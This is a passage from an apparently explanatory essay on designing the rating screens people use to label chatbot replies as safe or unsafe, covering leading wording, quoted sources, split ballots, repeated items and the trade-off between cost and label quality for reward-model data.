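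| The AI's verdict goes. After saving an answer, the rater reads a quoted source and can add a second answer | The verdict's influence on the rater | 20 |
| One reply in 20 comes back later | Nothing, but it reveals unstable answers | 4 |

The new screen takes 89 seconds, about three times as long as the old one. Most of the increase comes from the open question and the quoted source. If the developer uses the open question for a random tenth of replies and the source for a random fifth, the average falls to about 44 seconds. The developer can also compare replies with and without the open question to see whether the question changes what people click afterwards.

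A rater who has never heard of carbon monoxide poisoning may still click "safe" on the new screen, despite its better wording. The quoted source provides the missing knowledge, so the second answer, given after reading it, is probably the better label for training. The first answers are still worth keeping because they show how many people would have believed the chatbot.

The quoted source could still convey a verdict. If the developer attaches safety warnings only to replies that look dangerous, raters will soon learn that a warning means "unsafe". Harmless replies need quoted sources too, and the developer should select all the sources by the same procedure.

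### Neutrality, instructions and cost

The new question, "Is this reply safe or unsafe to follow?", isn't neutral either, because it makes people think about danger when someone reading the reply in ordinary life might not. No question is completely neutral, but some influence answers much more than others, and developers can measure the difference with a split ballot. A difference of one percentage point between two reasonable wordings hardly matters for most purposes, but if the difference is ten points, the developer should report both results and explain which wording fits the purpose of the data.

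Others will object that raters need firm instructions because they disagree when left to their own definitions. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues supports this objection, but a firm standard doesn't have to suggest the verdict on a particular reply. Raters can apply "unsafe means likely to cause serious injury" to any reply, whereas "advice about heating is usually unsafe" suggests a verdict before they have read one. One way to check an instruction is to ask whether a colleague who expects the opposite result would accept it. Worked examples should include replies just on either side of the line, so that raters learn where it is without learning which answer is more common.

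The most practical complaint is that careful elicitation costs too much at scale. For 100,000 ratings at $15 an hour, the original screen costs about $12,500 in wages, the full rewrite about $37,000 and the cheaper version about $18,000. Management and software would add to all three.

Some checks, such as repeated items and split ballots, need no more judgments for a large dataset than for a small one. If raters give the same answer to 80 per cent of 200 repeated items, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, whether the dataset contains 5,000 ratings or 5 million. Ghafouri and colleagues respond similarly to the complaint about cost. They recommend small sets of repeated items and targeted checks, but acknowledge that nobody knows the minimum needed to improve the data.

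With a fixed budget, a slower screen means fewer labels. The $12,500 that pays for 100,000 ratings on the original screen would pay for about 68,000 on the cheaper rewrite. For an estimate of the share of replies people consider safe, this widens the margin of error from about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, far less than the error from a leading question that moves the answer by ten points. The choice is harder when training a reward model, which also learns from the variety of examples. Losing a third of them could hurt it more than a mild slant in the wording. A developer could test this for a particular project by training one model on the larger set and another on the smaller, more carefully collected one.
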